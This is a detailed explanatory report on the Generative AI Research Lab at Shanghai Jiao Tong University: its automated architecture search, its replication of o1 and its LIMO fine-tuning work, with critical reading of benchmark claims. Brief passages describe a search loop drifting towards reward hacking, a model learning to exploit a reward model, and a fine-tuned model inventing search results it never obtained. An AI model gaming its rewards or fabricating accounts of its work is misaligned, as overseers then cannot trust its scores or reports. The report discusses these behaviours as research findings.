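# GAIR: the Generative AI Research Lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University

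## What is GAIR, and where does it stand in Chinese AI safety research?

The Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR) is a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Liu Pengfei, an associate professor at the university, leads it. The lab drew wide attention in late 2024, when it tried to replicate o1, the OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, and published its progress as it went. It followed in 2025 with LIMO, a model that learned to solve competition mathematics from about 800 worked examples. GAIR has also published on the honesty of language models, safety evaluation and the reliability of benchmarks, and that work put it on a list of China's main AI safety groups.

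### People and institutions

Liu's background is partly in evaluation. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as *Pengfei Liu 0003*, formerly of Fudan University and Carnegie Mellon University. An older GitHub profile, from his time as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute, features projects including ExplainaBoard, which breaks down where a language system does well or badly, and BARTScore, which grades generated text by the probability a language model assigns to it. Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists his research directions as the pretraining, generation and evaluation of natural language.

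GAIR's public pages give no founding date. The oldest dated item on its page at Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, is an August 2023 demo of Factool, a tool for checking factual claims in generated text. The page had 39 member accounts in July 2026, but this is only a rough guide to the lab's size because accounts can stay listed after people leave.

The lab's home institution is now the Shanghai Innovation Institute (SII), a newer organization for AI research and education. On GitHub, GAIR describes itself as part of SII "with joint effort from SJTU" (Shanghai Jiao Tong University). Liu signs papers with both affiliations, while some of his co-authors belong to SII and GAIR but not to the university.

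His stated ambition for the lab is AI that can do science. GAIR's name for this programme is the Walnut Plan, and its first project was the attempt to replicate o1, which GAIR presented as "transparent, real-time exploration" and as an experiment in how to communicate research. By 2025 the ambition had become more specific. Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, argued that human capacity limits the pace of AI research, and proposed AI systems that run their own experiments and design more powerful successors. (The first author is Yixiu Liu; Liu Pengfei is the corresponding author.)

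### How language models learn

A few terms recur throughout the lab's work. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers then train the model on example questions paired with the answers it should give. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model produces its own attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, so developers don't need to supply example answers. For mathematics, the reward often depends only on whether the final answer is right.

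A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Copying an ability this way takes few resources, so whether a lab used distillation matters when it claims to have replicated a rival's model independently.

Many of the scores come from two mathematics tests. AIME24 has 30 problems from a 2024 US competition, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points and small differences mean little. MATH500 has 500 problems from the test set of an older benchmark called MATH, so each is worth 0.2 percentage points.

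### From checking models to automating research

Judging by the dated demos on GAIR's Hugging Face page, nearly all of its early work concerned what models get wrong and how to measure it. The demos after Factool were a tool for visualising what drives preferences between answers (February 2024); BenBench, which checks for signs that a model was trained on benchmark questions (May 2024); BeHonest, an honesty benchmark (June 2024); and OlympicArena, a collection of competition problems (June 2024).

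OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 led the lab to shift to training models to reason, first with the O1 Replication Journey and then with LIMO. The lab next turned to agents, which are language models that act over many steps by running code or operating software. Its repositories now include ResearcherBench and WindowsAgentArena-V2, both for testing agents, and its 2026 output includes models and papers on pretraining data and automated research. The lab's most ambitious claims now concern AI that improves AI, but it still works on evaluation. In July 2026, a member of the lab posted a paper on the errors that language models make when they read data from tables.

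### The automated research loop

The 2025 paper introduced a system named ASI-Arch and applied it to *linear attention*. A standard Transformer, the design behind most language models, compares each word with all the words before it, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention replaces those comparisons with a memory of fixed size that the model updates as it reads. This takes much less computation for long texts, but the model can lose information, and researchers have proposed many schemes for deciding what to keep. ASI-Arch started from one of them, DeltaNet, and searched for better ones.

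The search runs as a loop, with language models in three roles:

1. The *Researcher* receives one of the ten best designs so far as a parent, plus summaries of four others from the top fifty. It writes a rationale for a new design and the code to implement it. Automatic checks reject proposals that repeat earlier ideas, cost too much to compute or let the model peek at the words it should be predicting.
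2. The *Engineer* trains a small model with the new design. If the code crashes, the error log goes back to the language model, which has to repair its own program.
3. The *Analyst* compares the result with those of closely related designs, to work out which change helped. It then retrieves relevant ideas from a store of notes on nearly 100 human-written papers, the "cognition base". Its analysis goes into the database for later rounds.

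Each design gets a fitness score, the average of three terms:

fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + judge]

Here Δloss and Δbenchmark are the improvements over DeltaNet in predicting text and in test scores. The sigmoid function σ magnifies small differences and caps large ones. The third term is a separate language model's rating of the design's novelty, complexity and correctness. Liu and colleagues added it because a search guided only by numerical results tends towards reward hacking, where scores rise without any real improvement. For the same reason, they rejected any design whose loss fell more than 10% below the baseline, treating that as a sign of leaked information.

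The system tried 1,773 designs on models of about 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet. The researchers retrained about 400 at 340 million parameters and counted 106 as state of the art. Together, the two stages took 20,000 GPU hours. The researchers then trained five finalists for longer, on 15 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

Liu and colleagues called the result the first demonstration of "Artificial Superintelligence for AI research" and compared it to Move 37, the unexpected move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. On the forum LessWrong, the person who started a thread about *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* found the title and abstract absurdly boastful. One commenter suspected that the winning designs had just been lucky in testing, and another thought it was too early to judge. The researchers have since given the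 paper a plainer title, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*.

It is reasonable to suspect luck in the results of the 106, because each had only a short training run at the larger size, and the results table lists one score per model with no measure of how much a repeat run would differ. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the results of the five finalists. All five predicted held-out Wikipedia text better than three human designs (DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2), and did so again in a later test at 1.3 billion parameters.

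The gains are small, though. In the first test, the best finalist averaged 48.51% on eight tasks, against 46.54% for DeltaNet. More than half of that gap came from one yes/no reading task on which DeltaNet did unusually badly. The same finalist led Mamba2 by 0.67 points.

Liu and colleagues also claimed to have found the first "scaling law for scientific discovery", because the number of successful designs rose in a straight line with computing time. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because the standard for success stayed fixed at DeltaNet, and any search with a constant success rate would give a straight line. The result would show that more computing produces better science only if the designs kept improving or the standard rose.

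### ASI-Evolve

In March 2026 the lab extended the method beyond architectures. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) applied the same basic loop to three parts of AI development.

| Task | Human baseline | Best result from the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention (average of 14 tasks, 1.3 billion parameters) | DeltaNet 51.04; Mamba2 51.38 | 52.01 |
| Cleaning of pretraining data (average of 18 benchmarks) | Uncleaned data 40.17; DCLM, a rival dataset, 42.42 | 44.13 |
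| RL algorithm (AIME24) | GRPO 20.00 | 31.67 |

The architecture result comes from the ASI-Arch search, which has now produced 105 successful designs by the current count. The five finalists were retrained at larger scale on 100 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues describe the gain of 0.97 points over DeltaNet as nearly three times that of the best recent human design, which is correct, but the human design gained only 0.34 points. Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed improvement on DeltaNet, scored below it in this test after scoring above it in the smaller one, so differences of about half a point can evidently change sign between set-ups.

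For the data task, the system wrote cleaning rules for each category of a 672-billion-token collection of academic text, tested them on 500 documents at a time and revised them. Models trained on the cleaned text gained 3.96 points on average. Almost nine tenths of that gain came from four multiple-choice tests: MMLU (general knowledge), a commonsense test and two medical exams. The model trained on uncleaned text scored close to chance on all four, so part of the gain may come from learning to handle the multiple-choice format. Scores on several other tests, including HellaSwag and DROP, fell slightly.

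The RL result looks larger. GRPO, the baseline, scores each attempt at a problem against the average of a group of attempts. One of the new algorithms instead compares each attempt with every other attempt and limits how much any one comparison can change the model. Over 300 rounds, the system found ten algorithms that beat GRPO on a small model, and three of them kept their advantage on a 14-billion-parameter model across all the subjects tested. The AIME24 gain equals three or four problems out of 30. The best algorithm also raised the MATH500 score from 82.0 to 85.6, which is firmer evidence because that test is much longer.

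Xu and colleagues traced where the ideas in the architecture search came from. Across all 1,773 designs, 51.7% of the ideas came from the human papers in the cognition base, 38.2% came from the system's own earlier experiments and 10.1% were new. Among the successful designs, the share from those experiments rose to 44.8%, while the share of new ideas fell to 6.6%. The system therefore succeeded mostly by recombining known ideas and learning from its own trials, as much human research does.

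Tests on a simpler puzzle, packing 26 circles into a square, support that reading. The search started slowly without the human papers but recovered, while removing the analysis step made it stall after a good start. The system does not write the low-level GPU code that speed depends on, so a more accurate design could still run slower than human-designed ones.

Other groups have also used agents to design neural architectures. Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, found designs that match or beat human ones and called this a clear step toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) treats ASI-Arch as a fixed pipeline and explores teams of agents that differ in what they remember and share.

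Neither of GAIR's two papers discusses the risks of automating AI research in its main text. The first mentions reward hacking, but only as a threat to the quality of the search. Liu and colleagues present their system as "a blueprint for self-accelerating AI systems" and have released the code. Xu and colleagues end by looking forward to the "self-evolution of the entire AI field", with people choosing the problems. The omission is striking given the debate in China. In July 2025, the month the first paper appeared, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control. Concordia AI reported the warning in its *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai.

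### Among Chinese safety groups

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, publishes the main survey of the field in China. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) lists GAIR among 11 key research groups. To qualify, a group needed at least one senior researcher who had guided three or more papers on the safety of frontier models since April 2023. Concordia AI counted researchers as guiding a paper if they were among its last two or three authors. GAIR was not among the four groups new to that edition, so it had already been on the October 2023 list. It was also one of eight groups whose senior safety researchers had received a best-paper award or nomination at a major conference, appeared in a ranking of highly cited scientists, or both.

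The listing is good evidence that GAIR counted as a safety group in May 2024. It is weaker evidence about the lab today, because it predates the turn to reasoning and automated research. The criterion also measures the volume of papers rather than their importance, and Concordia AI mentions many of the other groups, but not GAIR, in its summaries of notable papers.

Those summaries show the groups working on different problems. At Peking University, Yang Yaodong worked on the social side of alignment and on using weaker models to correct stronger ones, while another lab there read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. Tsinghua groups attacked models with altered images and tried to jailbreak teams of agents. Fudan's language processing group studied how to make models forget harmful material, how to watermark their output and how safely they use tools. Shanghai AI Laboratory built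 tests for misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. GAIR's safety work is closer to reliability research. It covers whether a model's claims are true, whether it admits ignorance and whether its test scores reflect its actual ability. These questions matter for safety, but they bear less directly on catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the closest comparison in that it also builds models and studies their safety. Safety is not its stated focus either, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the US-based think tank IAPS. But it has a far larger public role than GAIR. In 2025 it worked with Concordia AI to publish a strategy for reducing frontier risks, along with test results, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a national standards group on AI safety,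 as the newsletter AI Safety in China reported in 2026.

GAIR has no documented role in safety statements, standards work or international dialogues. The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. AI Safety in China lists Peking University, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory among the association's founding members, but not Shanghai Jiao Tong University or SII.

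## What did the O1 Replication Journey find out about training models to reason?

When OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the AIME24 problems on a single attempt, against 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning and showed that accuracy rose with more of that training and with more time to think, but it did not describe the algorithm or the training data. It also hid o1's chain of thought from users, who saw only a summary written by the model. Its reasons included competitive advantage and the hope of monitoring the unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation. Anyone trying to copy o1 therefore had only a handful of complete examples of its reasoning.

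GAIR put together a team within weeks. On the project page of *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), the lab describes the team's core members as mostly third- and fourth-year undergraduates and first-year PhD students. The team included failures in its progress reports so that other groups could avoid the same mistakes. Matching o1's performance was explicitly not the main goal.

### Part 1: manufacturing long thoughts

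*O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) started from eight chains of thought that OpenAI had released as examples. Harder problems generally had longer chains. The chain for a mathematics problem was 18,751 tokens long, while the one for an English comprehension question was 757. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" marked where o1 reconsidered.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses worked solutions that contain only the correct steps, so the model gets no examples of someone noticing a mistake. The O1 Replication Journey called this "shortcut learning". Its alternative, "journey learning", fine-tunes a model on long thoughts, which include the wrong steps and their corrections.

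No public dataset of such thoughts existed, so the team had to make one. They considered four approaches: searching a tree of possible steps, letting a model choose when to backtrack, staging a debate between two models, and having people write down their full thinking. The published training results come from the tree search. The report gives designs but no scores for the other three, which is less than readers might expect from its promise of full disclosure.

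The tree starts with a problem. DeepSeekMath-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, proposes several first steps, then several continuations of each, and so on until it reaches answers. Qin and colleagues had fine-tuned this model to write solutions in numbered lines, so that each line counts as one step.

The tree quickly becomes too large. With three options per step and a depth of ten, the last layer alone has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 steps. The team therefore kept at most K promising steps in each layer, which limits the total to about 3 × K × 10, or 60 steps when K = 2.

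Pruning requires a judge. The team first used Math-Shepherd, an open process reward model (a model that scores each step of a solution), but it struggled with hard problems. They replaced it with o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, which labelled each step right or wrong and explained why. On one set of labelled solutions, o1-mini had an F1 score of 0.855 and Math-Shepherd 0.734. (F1 combines missed errors and false alarms; a perfect judge scores 1.)

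A program then searches the pruned tree depth-first and writes down the steps it visits. It follows the path to the right answer, but at each point it may first take one wrong branch, follow it to the end without branching again, then return and take the correct step. The text includes the judge's explanation of the error. Without these limits on detours, failed attempts would fill the text. Models trained on the resulting drafts did poorly, so GPT-4o rewrote them to read smoothly while keeping the errors and corrections.

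One of the published outputs shows what a model learned from this. The problem asks for the least positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The model correctly works out that the number must end in 0 and that its digits must add up to a multiple of 3. It then adds 0 and 2, gets 2, and concludes that no number can work. After "Let's rethink this", it tries 20, 22 and 202, then 200, 220 and 2020, and finally 2220, whose digits add up to 6. This answer is right, and the model would have missed it by stopping at its first conclusion. But it found the answer by trying numbers, and the output doesn't include the short argument that the number needs three 2s followed by a 0.

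The self-checking is also unreliable. In another example the model accepts −16 = −10 − 7 as correct, and notices that something is wrong only when a later equation fails.

The main experiment compared the two kinds of training on the same problems. Qin and colleagues prepared two starting models, one fine-tuned on 120,000 solutions from GAIR's earlier Abel project and one on 6,998 solutions from PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset. They then trained each model on either 327 long thoughts or the 327 shortcuts from the same trees.

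| Training stage | MATH500, Abel start | MATH500, PRM800K start |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.2% | 29.0% |
| After 327 shortcuts | 38.6% | 34.8% |
| After 327 long thoughts | 47.0% | 42.8% |
| After long thoughts and preference training | 47.2% | 44.0% |

Training on long thoughts beat training on shortcuts by 8.4 points for the first starting model and 8.0 for the second, or 42 and 40 more problems solved out of 500. Two gains of that size are unlikely to be luck. The last row shows the effect of adding direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour its correct answers over its incorrect ones. With it, the first model solved only one more problem and the second solved six more.

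The cause of the gain is less certain. Qin and colleagues describe using GPT-4o to rewrite the long thoughts but not the shortcuts, so the two sets differ in length and polish as well as in whether they contain mistakes. A third set, long and polished but free of errors, would have separated these explanations. The pipeline also used OpenAI's o1-mini to judge the steps and GPT-4o to write the final text, so some of the improvement may be distillation.

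Qin and colleagues called journey learning the most crucial part of o1's technology that they had "successfully decoded". In the same report, they say their explanation of why long thoughts work is a hypothesis they don't have enough evidence to verify. The more cautious description fits the results better, because their best model scored 47.2% on MATH problems, while OpenAI had reported 85.5% for o1-preview, the first version of o1 it released.

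### Part 2: copying o1 directly

Six weeks later the team published a much simpler method in Part 2 of *O1 Replication Journey* (2024). They dropped the tree and distilled o1 through OpenAI's paid interface. OpenAI showed only a summary of the reasoning, so they prompted the model to expand that summary into a long thought. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), an outside review of attempts to reproduce o1, identifies the model they distilled as o1-mini. The training text was thus o1-mini's reconstruction of its reasoning, which may differ from the hidden original. GAIR fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on tens of thousands of these examples.

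The resulting model solved 13 of the 30 AIME24 problems. In GAIR's tests, o1-preview solved 12 and o1-mini 21. A lead of one problem is hardly evidence for the claim in the report's subtitle, "Surpassing O1-preview". *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) measured nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, more than one AIME24 problem is worth. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that one distilled 70-billion-parameter model scored anywhere from 30% to 70% on the 2025 AIME, depending on the run. OpenAI's own figure for o1-preview on AIME24 was 44.6%, or about 13.4 problems, which would put it slightly ahead of GAIR's model.

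The student model also did not outperform its teacher, o1-mini. *Scaling of Search and Learning* points out that o1-mini itself beats o1-preview on AIME, so a model distilled from o1-mini can beat o1-preview and still fall well short of o1-mini. The more solid finding is that a team of students could bring an open model into o1-preview's range on this test within weeks, without inventing anything.

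#### Side effects

The fine-tuning data contained only mathematics, so GAIR checked whether the model had changed in other ways. Its score on WildSafety, a set of safety questions, fell from 92 to 86.5. The overall safety score fell less, from 94.3 to 93.0, so most of the loss came from that one set. Safety-J, an evaluator built by GAIR, graded the answers.

The model's score for resisting sycophancy, which here means going along with a false claim in the user's question, improved from 89.70 to 92.65. Training a model to check its own steps plausibly leads it to check the user's premises too, though a single before-and-after comparison can't establish that. The model's habit of lengthy investigation also sometimes led it to write as if it had consulted a search engine and to invent the results.

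GAIR's project page nonetheless lists "reduced hallucination, and improved safety" among the findings of Part 2. The invented search results count against the first claim, and the safety scores contradict the second. These results also cast doubt on Part 1, where Qin and colleagues predicted that journey learning would make models more robust to attack and ethical constraints easier to apply, but tested neither. Training a model to reason at length about mathematics evidently does not by itself make its behaviour safer. A developer who fine-tunes a model this way would need to repeat its safety tests.

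#### The "bitter lesson"

GAIR presented its success as a warning that relying on distillation can harm a research field, and called this a "bitter lesson." The phrase comes from a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton made a different argument, that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise.

GAIR argued that a student model's ability is likely to level off near its teacher's, so further progress has to wait for someone else to build a better teacher. A lab that distils can also skip the difficult work on search, rewards and reinforcement learning that produced the teacher, and so never learns to do it. GAIR was most concerned about the effect on researchers' training, because students who can get a good score by collecting outputs and fine-tuning on them have little reason to work problems out from first principles. If labs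 also conceal the distillation, others will mistake copying for technical progress.

The point about skipped work is persuasive, and GAIR's own experience supports it, since Part 2 got much better results than Part 1 but revealed almost nothing about how OpenAI trained o1. The claimed ceiling is less certain, because a distilled model can then be trained with reinforcement learning, which can reward it for answers its teacher could not produce. Distillation is also a legitimate way to make a useful model cheaply, as long as its developers say what they did.

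To encourage such disclosure, GAIR proposed a Technical Transparency Index, which scores replication projects out of 100 for disclosing their data, methods and evaluation and for releasing their resources. GAIR gave Part 2 a score of 79 and described that score as perfect. The team had also withheld some of the distilled data, citing OpenAI's terms of use. The checklist is useful, but the score is weak evidence of GAIR's openness because GAIR designed the scale and graded itself. The index would also give a high score to a fully documented project whose method didn't work.

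### Part 3: medical reasoning

In January 2025 GAIR and another Shanghai Jiao Tong University group, SPIRAL Lab, applied distillation to medicine. Huang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *O1 Replication Journey*, collected 500 examples from o1 on medical exam questions and difficult clinical cases. One version of the data, "LongStep", used o1's visible, detailed solutions. The other, "LongMonolog", expanded o1's summarized thoughts into an inner monologue with reflection and self-correction. As a control, they trained the same models on ordinary chains of thought from GPT-4o. The scores below are averages over 2,227 test questions.

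| Model | Original | Ordinary chains | LongStep | LongMonolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.20 | 67.13 | 70.08 | 70.23 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 71.39 | 74.48 | 76.59 | 77.36 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.82 | 70.94 | 75.51 | 77.18 |

The headline gain of 6 to 11 points is the difference between the first and last columns. Compared with the control, the gain is about 3 to 6 points.

The table also offers some evidence on the question that Part 1 left open. LongStep has the length and detail of o1's answers without the wandering monologue, and it accounts for most of the advantage over ordinary chains. Adding the monologue raised the smallest model's score by 0.15 points and the largest model's by 1.67. In medicine, at least, the trial and error that journey learning emphasizes seems to have mattered less than thoroughness. The comparison with ordinary chains is confounded, because they came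 from a weaker teacher.

Huang and colleagues also found that prompting for step-by-step reasoning made several smaller models worse. Qwen2.5-7B's score, for example, fell from 51.23 to 49.61. They concluded that long reasoning helps a model only if it already has the relevant knowledge, an idea that GAIR made central to LIMO a month later.

### What DeepSeek-R1 confirmed and what it didn't

In the same month as Part 3, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model comparable to o1 and the method used to train it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best available test of GAIR's guesses, though it isn't direct evidence of what OpenAI did.

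DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded those with the correct final result and the required format. The GRPO algorithm then turned each reward r into an advantage A:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and have a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0 (ignoring the format reward), each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The negative advantage makes the steps in a wrong answer less likely.

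GAIR's description of what a reasoning model does has held up well against DeepSeek's results. Over training, R1-Zero's AIME24 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its reflections. Qin and colleagues had picked out both features in o1's examples. DeepSeek also agreed with them that ordinary fine-tuning data is weak, noting that human solutions often leave out reflection and verification. It confirmed the link between difficulty and length as well. On competition problems from 2024, the finished R1 used fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

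The O1 Replication Journey's account of where backtracking comes from has not held up. Journey learning assumes that developers must construct examples of backtracking and train the model on them, but R1-Zero started to backtrack during reinforcement learning because doing so led to more correct answers. OpenAI had named reinforcement learning as its method from the beginning, and GAIR had listed it as future work, but the team focused on constructing training data.

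However, reinforcement learning may have strengthened habits that the model already had rather than produced new ones. DeepSeek acknowledged that its base model had seen a great deal of reasoning text in pretraining, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek had also tried two ideas close to GAIR's and abandoned both. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects develop, summarizes the reasons. DeepSeek dropped process reward models because individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define and judge, and because a model in training learns to exploit the reward model. It dropped Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and scores them, partly because the scoring model was too hard to train.

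This counts against tree search as a route to o1, but only partly against Part 1. GAIR used its judge, o1-mini, once, to filter training data. The 7-billion-parameter model was not rewarded for scoring well with o1-mini, so it had no opportunity to learn to exploit the judge's errors. GAIR also kept to mathematics written in numbered lines, where steps are easy to separate. DeepSeek's success shows that a lab with a strong base model and enough computing power didn't need the tree, but not that the tree produced bad examples.

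DeepSeek still used fine-tuning on long thoughts, but in support of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began training the final R1 on a few thousand curated examples. That stage alone brought the model to 59.0% on AIME24. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 74.0%, and later stages to 79.8%. A modest number of long thoughts can therefore greatly improve a strong model, as GAIR had claimed, but reinforcement learning closed most of the gap between 59.0% and o1's level.

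Part 2's observations about distillation have held up best. DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models and released them. R1's full reasoning was public, so nobody had to reconstruct a model's reasoning from summaries any more. In *One Missing Piece for Open-Source Reasoning Models*, Chae, Kang and colleagues report that training on R1's chains became common practice and call the continued reliance on existing models a critical limitation, much as GAIR had warned. They tried to build long chains using models that had only learned to write short ones, which is close to the problem GAIR's tree was meant to solve.

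Reasoning models have improved greatly since GAIR's experiments. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports average AIME24 scores of about 43% to 48% for Qwen3-1.7B, which has a fortieth as many parameters as the GAIR model that solved 13 problems (43%) in 2024. OLMo-3-7B-Think, the same size as the model in Part 1, averages about 68% to 72%. Newer models may have been trained on these problems, which date from early 2024, but that is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

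## Can a few hundred examples teach a model to reason?

GAIR's medical experiments had suggested that long reasoning helps only a model that already knows the subject. In February 2025 the lab generalized this idea in *LIMO*, short for "less is more for reasoning" (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposed that a few well-constructed demonstrations are enough to make a model reason well once pretraining has given it thorough knowledge of a field. According to this LIMO hypothesis, the number of examples a model needs depends on how much it already knows and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge, not on how hard the problems are.

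The paper has two versions, both based on fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The February version used 817 examples and reported 57.1% on AIME24 and 94.8% on MATH500. The revised version, for the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), used 800 examples and reported 63.3% and 95.6%.

### Roots in LIMA

The idea goes back to a Meta project that Liu co-authored while at Carnegie Mellon. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts and answers, mostly from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of Alpaca, a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

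Zhou and colleagues explained this with the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis". It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

Asking people which answer they prefer tests style better than it tests ability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a particular task. The task-specific models did far better on school mathematics and multi-step questions. This counts against the view that fine-tuning adds only style, but it fits LIMO's claim quite well, since 1,000 examples of the right kind made a large difference. LIMO's claim is also easier to test, because competition problems have right answers.

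### How GAIR chose the examples

In the COLM version, Ye and colleagues selected the data in five steps:

1. They started with tens of millions of problems from existing collections, including past AIME papers.
2. They discarded every problem that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, could solve within four attempts.
3. A stronger reasoning model tried each remaining problem 32 times. They kept the problems it solved only one to three times, which left 2,125.
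4. Three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote solutions. A program scored each solution for length (30% of the score), checking words such as "verify" (20%), tentative words such as "perhaps" (25%) and connecting words such as "therefore" (25%).
5. They kept the best-scoring solution to each problem, ranked the results and took the top 800.

The score is crude, because a solution can contain the word "verify" without verifying anything. But other groups can repeat it more easily than the February version, which relied more on the team's own judgement of what made a solution good.

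Ye and colleagues say that LIMO needs only 1% of the training data that earlier approaches used. That figure counts only the final examples, not the candidate pool, the computing needed to filter it or the strong models that wrote the solutions. Through distillation, LIMO also benefits from DeepSeek-R1's large-scale reinforcement learning. Anyone who downloads the 800 examples saves a great deal of work, but the 1% doesn't measure what it takes to produce reasoning in the first place.

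### Which ingredients matter?

GAIR varied the solutions, the problems and the base model separately. Except where noted, the numbers here come from the February version.

To test the effect of solution quality, Ye and colleagues sorted different solutions to the same 500 problems into five quality levels. Models trained on the best level beat those trained on the worst by about 15 points on AIME24 and 12 on MATH500. However, the better solutions included more explanation and checking, and models trained on them also wrote longer answers. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of quality from that of length. The lab's earlier work on journey learning has the same problem.

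Later evidence suggests that careful selection among long solutions adds little. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,000 experiments on fine-tuning data for *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*. When they generated twice as many mathematics solutions as they needed, keeping a random half worked better than any filter they tried. All their solutions came from a reasoning model, whereas GAIR's lowest level consisted of bare steps. Both results make sense if long solutions are more useful than terse ones but differ little from each other in usefulness.

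The choice of problems seems to matter more. GAIR compared training on 500 easy problems from the MATH dataset, 500 harder ones from the same source and 500 from past AIME papers, all with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Changing the problems alone raised the AIME24 score by 16 points, to 51.5%. Some of the gain may come from practice on the same competition, but the AIME-trained model also did best on MATH500. Guha and colleagues also found that choosing mathematics questions that draw long responses improved results by about 4% compared with choosing at random.

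A model trained on past AIME problems with DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 51.5%, within six points of one trained on the full LIMO dataset. Most of the result therefore required a strong teacher model, but not a search through tens of millions of problems.

The most direct test of the hypothesis changed the base model. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat has the same architecture and size as LIMO's base model, Qwen2.5, but its pretraining data contained less high-quality mathematics and code. After training on the same LIMO examples, it scored 10.0% on AIME24, against 57.1% for Qwen2.5. In the COLM version of the paper, the scores were 9.2% and 63.3%. Model size can't explain the gap. Better pretraining is the obvious explanation, although the test problems also had more chance of appearing in the newer model's training data.

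The COLM version also varied the number of examples. The model made most of its gain with 400 examples. Larger sets, of up to 2,000, improved it further but by less, so "less is more" is an exaggeration even on GAIR's own evidence.

### Comparison with larger datasets

All the models in this table started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and Ye and colleagues reported all the scores.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | AIME24 | MATH500 |
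|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| LIMO, February 2025 | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |
| LIMO, COLM 2025 | 800 | 63.3% | 95.6% |

The paper's headline comparison with NuminaMath is misleading. NuminaMath contains ordinary worked solutions, while LIMO contains long thoughts, so the datasets differ in kind as well as size. Training on NuminaMath also made the model worse. Measured from the model's score before training, the February version's gain on AIME24 is 40.6 points rather than 50.6, which is still very large.

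OpenThoughts is a fairer comparison because its solutions also come from DeepSeek-R1. On AIME24, the model trained on it trailed the February version by 6.9 points, or about two problems out of 30. The MATH500 gap is wider, but GAIR's score for OpenThoughts looks too low. Guha and colleagues, whose project created the dataset, reported that a model with only 7 billion parameters scored 84.4% on MATH500 after training on OpenThoughts.

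Guha and colleagues' own 32-billion-parameter model trained on OpenThoughts averaged 83.7% across AIME24, MATH500 and AMC23, another competition test. GAIR's figures for the same tests average 70.4% for the model it trained on OpenThoughts and 81.3% for the February LIMO. The two groups used different evaluation software, which can affect scores. Guha and colleagues found that changing only the program that reads the final answers raised one model's MATH500 score from 84.4% to 89.0%.

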